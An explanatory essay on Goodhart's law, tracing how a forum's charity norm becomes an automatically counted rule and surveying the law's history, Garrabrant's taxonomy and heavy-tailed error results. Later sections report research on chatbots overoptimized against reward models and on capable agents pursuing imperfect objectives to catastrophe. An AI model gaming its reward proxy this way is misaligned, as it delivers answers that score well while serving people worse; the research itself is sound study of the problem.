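# Turning flexible community norms into measurable rules, and Goodhart's law

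## How a shared norm becomes a counted rule

Groups govern much of their members' conduct through norms, which are shared expectations, often unwritten, about how to behave. A group upholds a norm by approving of people who meet it and disapproving of people who don't. Many discussion groups, for example, expect members to argue in good faith. When a group grows, or its members quarrel over what a norm requires, it sometimes replaces the norm with a measurable rule, which is a written requirement whose violations anyone can identify by observing or counting. Wikipedia, for instance, limits editors to three reverts in 24 hours to restrain those who keep undoing each other's changes.

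A measurable rule is clearer than a norm and easier to enforce, but it is subject to Goodhart's law. The law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. Members may then satisfy the count but neglect its purpose. Writers on public administration, central banking and education have described versions of the problem, and it arises in any online community that moderates by rule.

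### One norm in five forms

Suppose a couple of hundred people discuss the planning of their city on a forum. The regulars expect one another to argue charitably, by which they mean answering the most reasonable version of what someone wrote. Nobody has written this down. When one member proposes closing the high street to cars on Saturdays and another replies "So you want every shop to go bankrupt", the others ignore the reply, or someone remarks that the proposal had nothing to do with ruining shops. Newcomers learn the norm by watching. It covers many things no one has listed, such as sarcasm, quoting half a sentence, and pouncing on a slip by someone who writes in a second language. It also depends on the situation, so two old friends can mock each other's bus routes and nobody minds. But a newcomer can break the norm without knowing it exists, and two regulars can hold different ideas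 of charity for years without finding out.

As the forum grows, someone puts a guideline on the front page: "Argue charitably. Reply to the strongest reasonable reading of what the other person wrote." Newcomers can now learn the expectation on their first day, and a member who feels misread can cite it. The guideline covers how to read an opponent but omits other parts of the norm, such as patience with beginners. Members who learned the norm by watching others still know about those parts, but members who learned it from the front page may not.

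Then the forum appoints moderators, who delete uncharitable replies and suspend repeat offenders. The guideline is now a standard, a written requirement that moderators must use judgment to apply in each case. They can weigh everything the regulars used to weigh, including the history between two people, and they can settle disputes that used to go unresolved. But the forum loses the variety of individual reactions, because two or three people now decide for everyone how much a snide reply matters, which each member used to decide for themselves. A suspended member can also fairly complain that a different moderator let a worse reply stand last week.

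After enough of these complaints, the moderators adopt the measurable rule "Restate the other person's view before disagreeing with it." Anyone can see whether a reply opens with a restatement, so members can predict what will get them into trouble, and moderators have less room for favouritism. Ribbonfarm's *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* (2016) attributes the popularity of metrics to the fact that people can make rules out of them and the rules often work. But following the rule no longer closely matches being charitable. "You want to close the high street. That is idiotic" complies despite being uncharitable, while "Small correction, the bus runs every twenty minutes" breaks the rule and harms nobody. The moderators could insist that a restatement be fair, but that would require judgment again and turn the rule back into a standard.

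Finally, the forum automates the rule. Each reply form gets a box for the restatement, members mark whether they are disagreeing, and a program counts the disagreeing replies that leave the box empty. Three in a month lock the account for a week. The count takes almost no effort per case and treats a founder and a newcomer alike. It also lets moderators track, for the first time, the share of disagreements that include a restatement each month. But no one reads the reply before the penalty is applied. The correction about the bus counts as much as an insult, and a member can avoid being counted by pasting the other person's first sentence into the box.

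### Goal, proxy and target

A goal is what people want a norm or rule to bring about. The forum's goal is for members to understand each other's views before they fight over them, but nobody can observe understanding directly across thousands of replies. So the forum uses filled boxes as a proxy, a measure that stands in for a goal that is harder to observe. A researcher interviewed by the University of Bonn (2023) gives the example of schools, which want knowledge but cannot assess it perfectly, so they use test scores. A proxy becomes a target when somebody attaches reward, penalty or status to it, as the forum did when it made a locked account the penalty for empty boxes.

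*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) puts these ideas into symbols. A system has a set of possible states *s*. The person who sets the rule, called the regulator, has a true goal *G(s)*, a number for how good each state is. The regulator lacks the information to act on *G*, so they use a proxy *M(s)*, choose a threshold *c*, and permit only the states where *M(s)* ≥ *c*.

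On the forum, let *s* be one member's disagreeing replies over a month, and let *G(s)* be how well the member understood the people they were answering. If each empty box scores minus one, *M(s)* is the month's total, and the program leaves the account open as long as *M(s)* ≥ −2. The rule is useful to the extent that months with a high *M* also have a high *G*. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of that statistical relationship caused by optimization, meaning the search for states that score well on *M*. They identify four ways this can happen.

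The further *M* is from *G*, the more room there is for such a collapse, and some measurable rules leave very little. If the forum bans members from posting one another's home addresses, the breach that moderators look for is practically the same as the harm they want to prevent. The restatement rule leaves more room, because a restatement is only a sign of understanding, and anyone can produce one without understanding.

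### Writing down, making precise, attaching consequences

People who oppose or recommend "formalizing" a norm often treat three separate changes as one: writing the norm down, making it precise, and attaching consequences to it. The forum made these changes at different times.

| Form | Written | Precise | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspoken expectation | No | No | Other members' disapproval |
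| Guideline | Yes | No | Other members' disapproval |
| Moderated standard | Yes | No | Deletion or suspension, at a moderator's judgment |
| Measurable rule | Yes | Yes | Deletion or suspension, at a moderator's judgment |
| Automatic count | Yes | Yes | A week's lock after three empty boxes |

This order is only one of several. A norm can be precise but unwritten, as when every regular knows not to post twice in a row. A moderator can impose a heavy penalty under a vague rule, such as banning someone for "bad faith". A group can also measure behavior precisely without penalizing it. For example, the forum's program could privately show each member a figure for their own restatements and do nothing else with it.

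Distinguishing the changes helps identify which one caused a problem or an improvement. If the forum gets worse after it automates the rule, a critic may conclude that the members should never have written their norm down, when the account lock caused the trouble. A defender of the count can just as easily credit the penalty with an improvement that a clearly worded guideline would have produced alone. Economists of law, who compare the costs of rules and standards, are mainly concerned with precision, and their results do not establish what a penalty does.

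Setting a target may have an effect beyond that of measuring. *Central government and frontline performance*, a paper on British public services, argues that once officials can see a gap between actual and prescribed performance, they want others to see them doing something about it, and so they move from measuring performance to managing it. Measures without targets, which the paper describes as the usual American practice, do not prompt that move in the same way. This argument is about officials' motives more than measured results, but it fits the forum well enough, since a chart of restatements shows no shortfall until someone sets a target of 90 per cent.

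### Where the idea came from

Doubts about quantitative measures predate Goodhart's law. In 1938 Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon published *Measuring Municipal Activities*, a review of ways to evaluate police, libraries, parks and other city services. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Holding accountability to account*, they found quantitative measures mostly inappropriate. Each service had several purposes, weighting those purposes required difficult judgments, and differences between cities might reflect local conditions as easily as effort.

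V. F. Ridgway extended the point to organizations in general in a 1956 article, "Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements". Ness Labs, in *The fallacy of “what gets measured gets managed”*, quotes him calling quantitative measures "undoubtedly useful" but objecting to their indiscriminate use, where "the cure is sometimes worse than the disease". According to a summary by the accounting professor James R. Martin, Ridgway looked at organizations that used a single measure, several measures, or a composite, and found undesirable consequences in all three. One of his cases was a public employment service that judged its interviewers by a count. Ridgway's cases suggest that counting more things, the obvious repair for the forum, causes problems of its own, though a collection of cases cannot show how often.

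Goodhart's contribution came out of British monetary policy in the 1970s. In 1971 the authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, calls the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Economists had estimated demand-for-money functions, equations that relate the amount of money people and firms want to hold to factors such as income and interest rates. With a reliable equation of this kind, a central bank can predict how a change in interest rates will affect the stock of money. The Bank of England's *A transactions demand for money* reported in 1978 that the existing equations had "failed to forecast at all accurately" after September 1971.

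Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *Goodhart's Law, or duck-shoving* (Young, 2025) gives the fuller phrasing, which begins "Ignoring Goodhart's law". Goodhart made the remark in passing in the paper, and in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data* he called it "a throwaway line in a speech".

Goodhart's law, read closely, is narrower than its reputation suggests. It applies when someone finds a pattern in data and then tries to use it for control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the pattern is real but depends heavily on the institutions in force while the data accumulated. Using the pattern for control changes the conditions that produced it. In the monetary case, according to a reference book quoted by McIntyre (2000), financial institutions can easily devise new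 types of assets, so when a central bank tries to control one kind of money, the public may switch to another.

Goodhart's 1975 remark applies to the forum's rule only if the moderators based the rule on an observed regularity. Suppose they had read through a year of old threads and noticed that replies that opened with a restatement seldom led to quarrels. Restating was voluntary then, so the people who did it were mostly people who wanted to understand. A requirement to restate brings in everybody else, and the old pattern gives little guidance about how they will behave. If the moderators simply thought the rule sounded sensible, Goodhart's remark does not apply, however badly the rule turns out, because there was no regularity to collapse.

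In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social indicators such as test scores and crime figures. In the wording that Manheim and Garrabrant reproduce, the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more it will attract "corruption pressures" and tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's collapsed regularity leaves the authority with a useless measure, while Campbell adds that using the measure also damages the activity itself. On the forum, Goodhart's problem is that moderators can no longer learn anything from the restatement figure. Campbell's is that the conversation has got worse, because members now have to read through grudging paraphrases to reach the argument. Either problem can occur without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

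The popular wording came later still, and neither man wrote it. In a chapter on accountability, Hoskin (1996) worded the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took it up in a March 1997 lecture on the auditing of British universities. *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) credits Hoskin and gives the version that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example is the 2.1, the upper second-class degree. The more students and universities come to expect one, the less it distinguishes one student from another, even if nobody cheats.

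This version replaces Goodhart's statistical regularity with any measure, and his "will tend to" with "ceases". The *Goodhart's Law* tag page on LessWrong, a discussion forum where the idea is common, is broader still. It applies the law to any proxy for something people value, once that proxy becomes the target of optimization pressure, meaning how hard people or systems search for ways to raise it. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that increasingly broad interpretation may have made the term ambiguous. The broad version is a good reason to be suspicious of targets, but a remark about British money demand is not enough evidence that it holds for all of them.

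### The point in dispute

According to the popular wording of Goodhart's law, the damage begins when a measure becomes a target. In the forum, that would be when moderators start deleting replies for lacking a restatement, or at the latest when the program starts locking accounts. Everything before that would be safe, including a program that only counts.

Ridgway's article gives a reason to doubt this. According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, its most quoted point is that people tend to read even a measure meant purely for information as a definition of what matters in their job. A monthly chart of restatements might then shift members' effort from understanding to restating, even without a penalty. Hoskin has a different objection to the popular reading. He argues that if managers blame only targets, they will keep looking for a better target,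 or a better way to stop people from beating it, and will never question the measuring.

A counted rule may also help. A member who has to fill in the box may read the other person's post properly for the first time, and a crude count may do better than three tired moderators who disagree with each other. Whether a step does harm depends on how well the previous form of the norm worked, and on many forums it did not work very well. It presumably also depends on how far the proxy is from the goal, how much members gain by meeting the proxy but not the goal, and whether anyone can set the count aside when it gives an absurd result. At which step, and under which of these conditions, does turning a norm into a counted rule begin to harm the goal?

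## Why measures stop tracking their goals

Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, distinguished four ways a proxy can diverge from its goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant later subdivided several of them. The planning forum could suffer from any of the four, and a remedy for one may be useless against another. Some only make a rule's results disappointing, while others can make them worse than if the forum had never counted anything.

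### Four mechanisms on one forum

Suppose the forum has no rule about restating yet and needs a new moderator, ideally the member who best understands opponents. Someone counts how often each member restated an opponent's view in last year's threads and proposes the member with the highest count. Members who understand more tend to restate more, so the count is a sensible proxy. But some people restate because they are wordy. The member with the highest count is probably both wordier and more understanding than average, so their understanding is likely to be less exceptional than their count. This is regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental of the four because any inexact measure produces it. Garrabrant also calls it the most benign, since the member with the highest count is still the most likely to understand opponents best.

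In extremal Goodhart, a pattern that holds over the ordinary range fails at the extreme. Among people who restate between 5 and 50 times a year, the count may track understanding well, but the member with 900 opens every reply with "What I hear you saying is" and a pasted sentence. Garrabrant's example is that height helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant explain that the pattern may always have been more complicated than it looked in the ordinary range, or a different process may take over beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows. Garrabrant suggests choosing a high value but not the highest, so the forum would look among the members with 40 or 50 restatements.

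Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy instead of only using it to choose. Last year's members restated because they had understood. If the forum now makes everyone restate, the count will go up but understanding may not, just as taking up basketball doesn't make a person taller. Garrabrant's test is whether the failure disappears when one only picks among existing cases. Causal Goodhart therefore can't affect the choice of a moderator based on old threads, but it can affect a rule.

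Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes it as closely related to Goodhart's law. In 1976, Robert Lucas objected to using equations estimated under one economic policy to predict the effects of another. People plan around the current policy, so a new policy changes the behaviour that the equations summarize. For example, if households saved most of a tax rebate they expected to get only once, a government can't conclude that they would save most of a permanent tax cut.

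In adversarial Goodhart, someone with a different aim exploits the measure. A member who wants to humiliate opponents can write "So your view is that shopkeepers should starve while cyclists enjoy themselves", which counts as a restatement but is uncharitable. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish people who already had such an aim from people whose motive comes from the reward itself. They call the second case a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A member who pastes text into the box to keep their account open is doing much the same thing.

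Garrabrant thinks the adversarial mechanism is the main one behind Goodhart's original remark and is very difficult to avoid. He suggests keeping the measure secret as one partial defence. That could work for choosing a moderator but not for a rule, since members can't follow a rule they haven't seen.

### What ordinary errors cost

A small calculation shows how much the regressional mechanism costs by itself. Let *V* be a member's understanding, let *X* be everything else that affects how much they restate, and let the count be *U* = *V* + *X*, with all three measured from the forum's average. Suppose *V* and *X* are independent, and each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Because *V* and *X* have the same distribution, a given total comes on average half from each, so the expected *V* of a member with count *U* is *U*/2. Gao, Schulman and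 Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general version, which for means of zero is

E[*V* | *U*] = *U* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)).

The noisier the proxy, the smaller the share of a high score that reflects the goal.

*U* has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The top scorer among 1,000 members therefore has a *U* of about 4.6, which is twice their expected *V* of about 2.3. If the forum could observe understanding directly, it would find a member with a *V* of about 3.2. But 2.3 is still far above the average of 0, and searching more widely keeps helping. The top scorer among a million members would have a *U* of about 6.9 and an expected *V* of about 3.4.

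*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's post, argues that regressional error isn't what Goodhart meant. If taller players are better on average across the whole range of heights, then height is an imperfect guide throughout and no worse among the tallest. It would reserve Goodhart's name for failures that go beyond this unavoidable error.

The calculation mostly supports that objection. The correlation between *U* and *V* is about 0.71 across all members but only about 0.25 among those who score above 4.6, because their counts are so close together that differences in *X* outweigh differences in *V*. The popular saying that a target ceases to be a good measure is therefore true for ranking the best members against one another, but the count is still a good way to find one of them. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) use "benign"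 for cases like this, where the correlation falls towards zero while the goal keeps rising, so regressional error is not evidence that a target does harm.

### When a few errors are enormous

So far the errors have been normally distributed, which makes very large ones almost impossible. Now suppose that a few members restate far more than their understanding would suggest. *V* is distributed as before, but *X* follows Student's *t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which also has a single central peak but a much heavier tail. The chance that *X* exceeds 10 is now about one in a thousand, compared with about one in 10²³ for the normal error.

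The best of 1,000 members now typically scores about 12. When errors were normally distributed, a high total most likely came from a high *V* and a high *X* together. But a *V* of 6 occurs about once in a billion members, while an *X* of 12 is not unusual for the largest error in a group of 1,000. The top scorer is therefore almost certainly someone with fairly ordinary understanding and a huge error.

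The expected *V* at a high score depends on the tail of the error distribution, where the probability density of an error *x* falls roughly as 1/*x*⁴. Someone with total *U* and understanding *V* has an error of *U* − *V*. When *V* is small compared with *U*, the density at that error is about 1 + 4*V*/*U* times the density at *U*. Averaging *V* with those weights gives 4 × Var(*V*)/*U*, which is 4/*U* because Var(*V*) is 1. Expected *V* therefore shrinks as *U* grows, once *U* is large, whereas with normal errors it always rises.

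| Score on *U* | Expected *V*, normal errors | Expected *V*, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

The winner's expected *V* in a group of 1,000 drops from 2.3 to about 0.35, and in a group of a million it is below 0.04. The forum would do better choosing from only twenty members, because the winner would usually score between 2 and 6, where a high count still goes with a fairly high *V*.

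Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat optimization as accepting only cases in which *U* exceeds a rising threshold. If *V* and *X* are independent, *X* has a heavy tail (one that falls more slowly than any exponential curve, plus a technical condition), and the tail of *V* is sufficiently lighter, then the expected *V* returns to its overall average as the threshold rises. If instead the tail of *X* falls faster than any exponential, and *V* has no upper limit, the expected *V* grows without limit. They call the first outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". The name is strong for this case, because the expected *V* ends up where it would have been without any selection. The forum loses the benefit it would have had from selecting moderately.

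El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied how the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers changes as selection becomes stricter. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful. The outcome depends mainly on how the tail of the error compares with the tail of the goal. The table combines their cases with those of Majka and El-Mhamdi, who use slightly different definitions of weak and strong.

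| Goal | Error | Relation between them | What happens to the goal as selection tightens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, less variable than the goal | Independent or correlated | Keeps rising | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Independent | Rises, then stays level | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law (heavy tail) | Independent | Rises, then falls back to the average | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
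| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Independent | Keeps rising, and the correlation approaches 1 | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Exponential | Power law | Large errors go with low goals | Falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| No lower limit | Power law | Heaviest tail where the goal is worst | Falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rough guide to how strict selection can safely be when errors have heavy tails. If the overall correlation between measure and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, which most people would consider excellent, this means selecting at least the top 49 per cent. Selecting only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are for a bounded goal and aren't general limits. When the goal also had a heavy tail, though a lighter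 one than the error's, selection could be much stricter before it became counterproductive. In one such example, where the error's spread was 1/256 of the goal's, this happened only at around the top one in four million.

### When the errors depend on the goal

Most of these results assume that error and goal are independent, and on the forum they probably aren't. A member who pastes a hostile caricature into every reply has a very high count but shows very little charity, so the largest errors occur where charity is lowest.

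Kwa and colleagues show why independence matters with an example that has no heavy tails. Let *V* be normal with variance 1. When *V* lies between −1 and 1, let the error be normal with variance 4, and otherwise let there be no error. On the forum, members of middling understanding would restate erratically, while the best and worst would restate exactly as much as one would expect. The errors average zero at every level of *V*, so the measure is unbiased. But a very high score nearly always comes from a middling member with a large error, because the best members have no error to raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the expected *V* as the score rises. With these numbers the limit works out at 1, the top of the middling range, but their point still holds, because with independent errors the expected *V* would have grown without limit.

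For jointly normal variables, Majka and El-Mhamdi found that dependence changes less. If *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* the covariance between them, the expected goal above a high threshold *m* is approximately

*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, this gives *m*/2, as before. Requiring the goal to vary more than the error guarantees that *a* + *c* is positive, so the goal rises with the threshold.

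In their other case, the goal follows an exponential distribution, and the error has a power-law tail and tends to be large when the goal is small. As selection tightens, the expected goal falls towards zero, the lowest value it can take. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, whereas lighter tails were safer when the errors were independent. This happens because, with a lighter tail, an error of a given size is more unusual and occurs only when the goal is even lower. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing which cases have the large errors as well as how heavy the tail is.

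Dependence of this kind can arise when a measure leaves out the effects of acting on it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose stated tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure used to choose among versions of the program underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction, as the simulation defined it. The best version scored 56,539 on satisfaction, but the version with the highest measure scored 986. A simulation with hand-picked settings isn't compelling evidence about real systems, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present it as such, but it does show that picking the version with the highest measure can give a very poor result even when the measure correlates strongly with the goal overall.

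### Why higher stakes make a count less informative

The errors in these models don't change when more depends on the measure, but on the forum they would, because members who stand to gain from a high count can raise it. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik analysed this in *Muddled Information* (2019). In their model, people differ in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can inflate the signal that others use to judge them.

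In a simplified version of the argument, suppose a member would restate *η* times a month if nothing depended on it. Each further restatement earns a reward *s*, but raising the count to *a* takes effort of (*a* − *η*)²/2*γ*, where *γ* is higher for members who find it easier to inflate the count. The member does best by choosing *a* = *η* + *sγ*. If everyone had the same *γ*, all counts would rise by the same amount and the ranking wouldn't change, however high the reward. The ranking can change because *γ* differs between members, some of whom have more spare time, fewer scruples or a better script.

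If *η* and *γ* are independent and vary equally, *η* accounts for 1/(1 + *s*²) of the variation in counts. That is 80 per cent when *s* is 0.5, half when *s* is 1, and 10 per cent when *s* is 3. Unlike this version, Frankel and Kartik's model lets the reward depend on what observers infer from the signal, but they also conclude that as the stakes rise, observers learn more from the signal about people's ability to game it and less about how they would naturally behave.

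The argument assumes that inflating the count achieves nothing else. If members who restate more for the reward also come to understand more, a higher stake does some good even though it makes the count less informative. The argument also suggests that the size of the penalty matters separately from the precision of the rule, so a forum could keep the same count and get more information from it by lowering the stakes attached to it.

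This kind of gaming belongs to Garrabrant's adversarial category. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* calls the category good to have but extremely broad compared with the others, and suggests dividing it by what went wrong with the incentive. In some cases, the highest possible score goes to something nobody wanted. In others, the best outcome scores highest, but the incentive is wrong for some lesser outcomes. For example, if a tax rate jumps from 10 to 15 per cent for anyone who earns more than a certain amount, people just above the line would gain by earning less. The forum's limit of three empty boxes has a similar defect, because a member can leave two empty every month without penalty. In still other cases, people corrupt the reporting, like executives who inflated earnings statements when their bonuses depended on reported earnings.

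Manheim replied to the response and agreed that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed more work. He added that failures involving several people are the same ones that can affect a single decision-maker, but are caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. The two positions are compatible. A member who pastes a restatement exploits a causal weakness, since restating doesn't produce understanding, and the member's motive explains why they exploited it. The narrower division is more useful for repairing a rule, because moving a threshold doesn't prevent false reports.

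### An experiment in which the goal was visible

This is hard to test on people, because they need a proxy only when they can't observe the goal. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by using an artificial goal. Companies that train chatbots often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then use the choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. They then adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and pushing the chatbot too far towards high scores can make its answers worse.

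Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and defined its score as the goal. This "gold" model judged 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those judgments to serve as proxies, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then see both the proxy score and the gold score of any answer, however hard they optimized.

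They optimized in two ways. One was to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score, much as the forum picked the best of 1,000 members. The other was reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the chatbot towards higher scores. With both, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept going up. To measure how hard they were optimizing, they used *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a measure of how far the answers have moved from those of the original chatbot. For the best of *n* answers, the gold score followed

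*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with *n* up to 1,000 and then tested it with *n* up to 60,000, where it held. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*), and used up much more distance for the same gain, so the same *d* doesn't mean the same pressure under both methods.

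Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, led to better gold scores and a smaller decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger chatbot did not peak noticeably sooner than a smaller one, although Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

They also interpreted the curve in terms of the four mechanisms. Regressional error with normal noise can't explain the fall, because in that model the expected goal always rises with the proxy. They attributed the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. For example, a proxy trained on ordinary answers, where longer ones tend to be better, may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. This interpretation is reasonable, but the experiment didn't isolate the mechanisms. It also didn't test the adversarial mechanism, because they didn't think these models could manipulate the proxy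 deliberately.

The experiment's largest limitation is its artificial goal. It used the scores of a gold model trained on human judgments, and did not measure any gap between those scores and what people really want. The gold and proxy models were also of the same general type, so they may have shared blind spots that a human judge would not have. Forum members, unlike chatbots under optimization, can also talk to each other, resent a rule or decide to ignore it. The experiment does show that optimizing for a proxy can help up to a point and then do harm, even when no one intends to cheat.

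Kwa and colleagues later looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models. They used each model to score 30,000 random sequences of text fragments, and used one of them to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. Most of the scores looked light-tailed. According to their theorem, the fall that Gao and colleagues saw should not have happened if the errors were light-tailed and independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the goal, so that the answers the proxy overrates most also tend to be bad. But they can't rule out that the reward models in the earlier experiment had heavier tails.

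Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to study how much pressure a given amount of data can support. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached. This peak grew very slowly, roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises that square root by only about 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and the plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

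Their theory gives a reason for it. For independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation *σ*, the gain over the original chatbot can't exceed

*σ* × √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is the permitted divergence, *M* the number of comparisons and *p* the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence can't raise this ceiling, and it risks the fall. Better measurement therefore buys room for more pressure, but at a steep price. Aouad and colleagues also note that other researchers have found the same rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model, and that combining several reward models can reduce the damage.

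### Is failure inevitable?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can write down human preferences completely, so a general-purpose AI system's training objective will always differ from what its developers want. Without an exact description of the true goal, nobody can work out the tail of the error distribution or predict where further optimization will start to do harm. They consider harm the plausible default if optimization continues, and conclude that developers need to limit optimization on principle.

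The first part of this argument is convincing, and it applies to forums too, since nobody can write down everything that charity involves. But an unavoidable error guarantees only the regressional shortfall, under which the highest-scoring option is still the best choice. The claim that harm is the default also depends on the judgment that errors are usually heavy-tailed or concentrated where the goal is served worst. Maier and colleagues support this judgment by pointing out that the error can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves open. That makes it plausible for a powerful system with many options, but they do not measure the tails of any error distribution. Not knowing where the breaking point lies is a reason to leave a margin and keep checking, but it isn't evidence that the breaking point is near.

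*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models an agent that pursues a fixed, imperfect objective based only on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent produces catastrophic results, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes, so the same proxy is useful under moderate pressure.

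An imperfect proxy will therefore always fall short of its goal, but whether it does harm depends on how hard people try to raise the measure, how large the rare errors are, whether those errors fall in the cases that serve the goal worst, and whether raising the measure by other means changes what it reflects. A group can learn some of this as it goes. Garrabrant suggests using a second proxy, with errors independent of the first, to estimate the true value of whatever the first one selected. On the forum, a moderator could read twenty of the counted restatements each month and judge whether they were fair.

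The pressure a rule puts on a measure also depends on the rule's form. The results about tails concern extreme selection, so they apply most directly to a contest, such as a prize for the member with the most restatements. A rule that locks accounts after three empty boxes sets a low minimum and gives members no reason to go far beyond it. Its likely failures are causal, when members write the required restatement without understanding what they're restating, and adversarial, when they paste one in without trying.

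## The case for written, measurable rules

Supporters of measurable rules can accept that some members will paste text into a box to keep their accounts open. They compare the rule with what the forum had before, when moderators spent hours on each complaint and reached different verdicts, and newcomers learned what the charity norm required by being suspended for breaking it. Their argument is partly about the work of moderation and partly about power. A rule that gives the wrong answer in one case out of ten may still be better than a sound principle that nobody applies consistently.

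### When a rule repays the work of writing it

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas officials decide most of what a standard requires afterwards, when they judge a case. A court applying a 55-mile-an-hour limit on an expressway only has to find out how fast the driver was going, but a court applying a ban on driving at an excessive speed must also decide what speed was excessive.

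Lawmakers do that work once when they write a rule, but a standard leaves it to the courts in every case, and to drivers who want to know how fast they may go. Rules therefore take more work to create but less to apply. Kaplow concludes that rules are the better choice when similar cases recur often. When cases are rare or vary widely, a standard saves lawmakers from settling questions that may never come up.

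Suppose the forum's moderators need 100 hours to write and test the restatement rule. Applying it takes 1 hour a case, including the correspondence, while judging whether a reply was charitable takes 5. After *N* cases, the rule has taken 100 + *N* hours and judgment would have taken 5*N*, so the rule saves time after 25 cases.

Moderators also make mistakes, such as punishing a harmless correction or excusing a sneer, and mistakes lead to appeals and lost members. If *W* is the time spent writing the rule, *S* the time it saves per case, *D* the rule's error rate minus judgment's error rate, and *E* the cost of an error in hours, the rule breaks even after

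*N* = *W* / (*S* − *D* × *E*)

cases, provided the bottom of the fraction is positive. Suppose the rule gives the wrong result in 10 per cent of cases and judgment in 4 per cent. If an error costs 20 hours, the rule saves 4 hours a case but loses 1.2 to additional errors, and it breaks even at about 36 cases. If an error costs 100 hours, each case costs 11 hours under the rule and 9 under judgment, so the rule never pays, however many cases arise. The dividing line is an error cost of about 67 hours.

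| Rule's error rate | Judgment's error rate | Cost of an error | Cases needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors ignored | Errors ignored | None | 25 |
| 10% | 4% | 20 hours | 36 |
| 10% | 4% | 100 hours | Never |
| 15% | 4% | 20 hours | 56 |
| 24% | 4% | 20 hours | Never |
| 10% | 12% | 20 hours | 23 |

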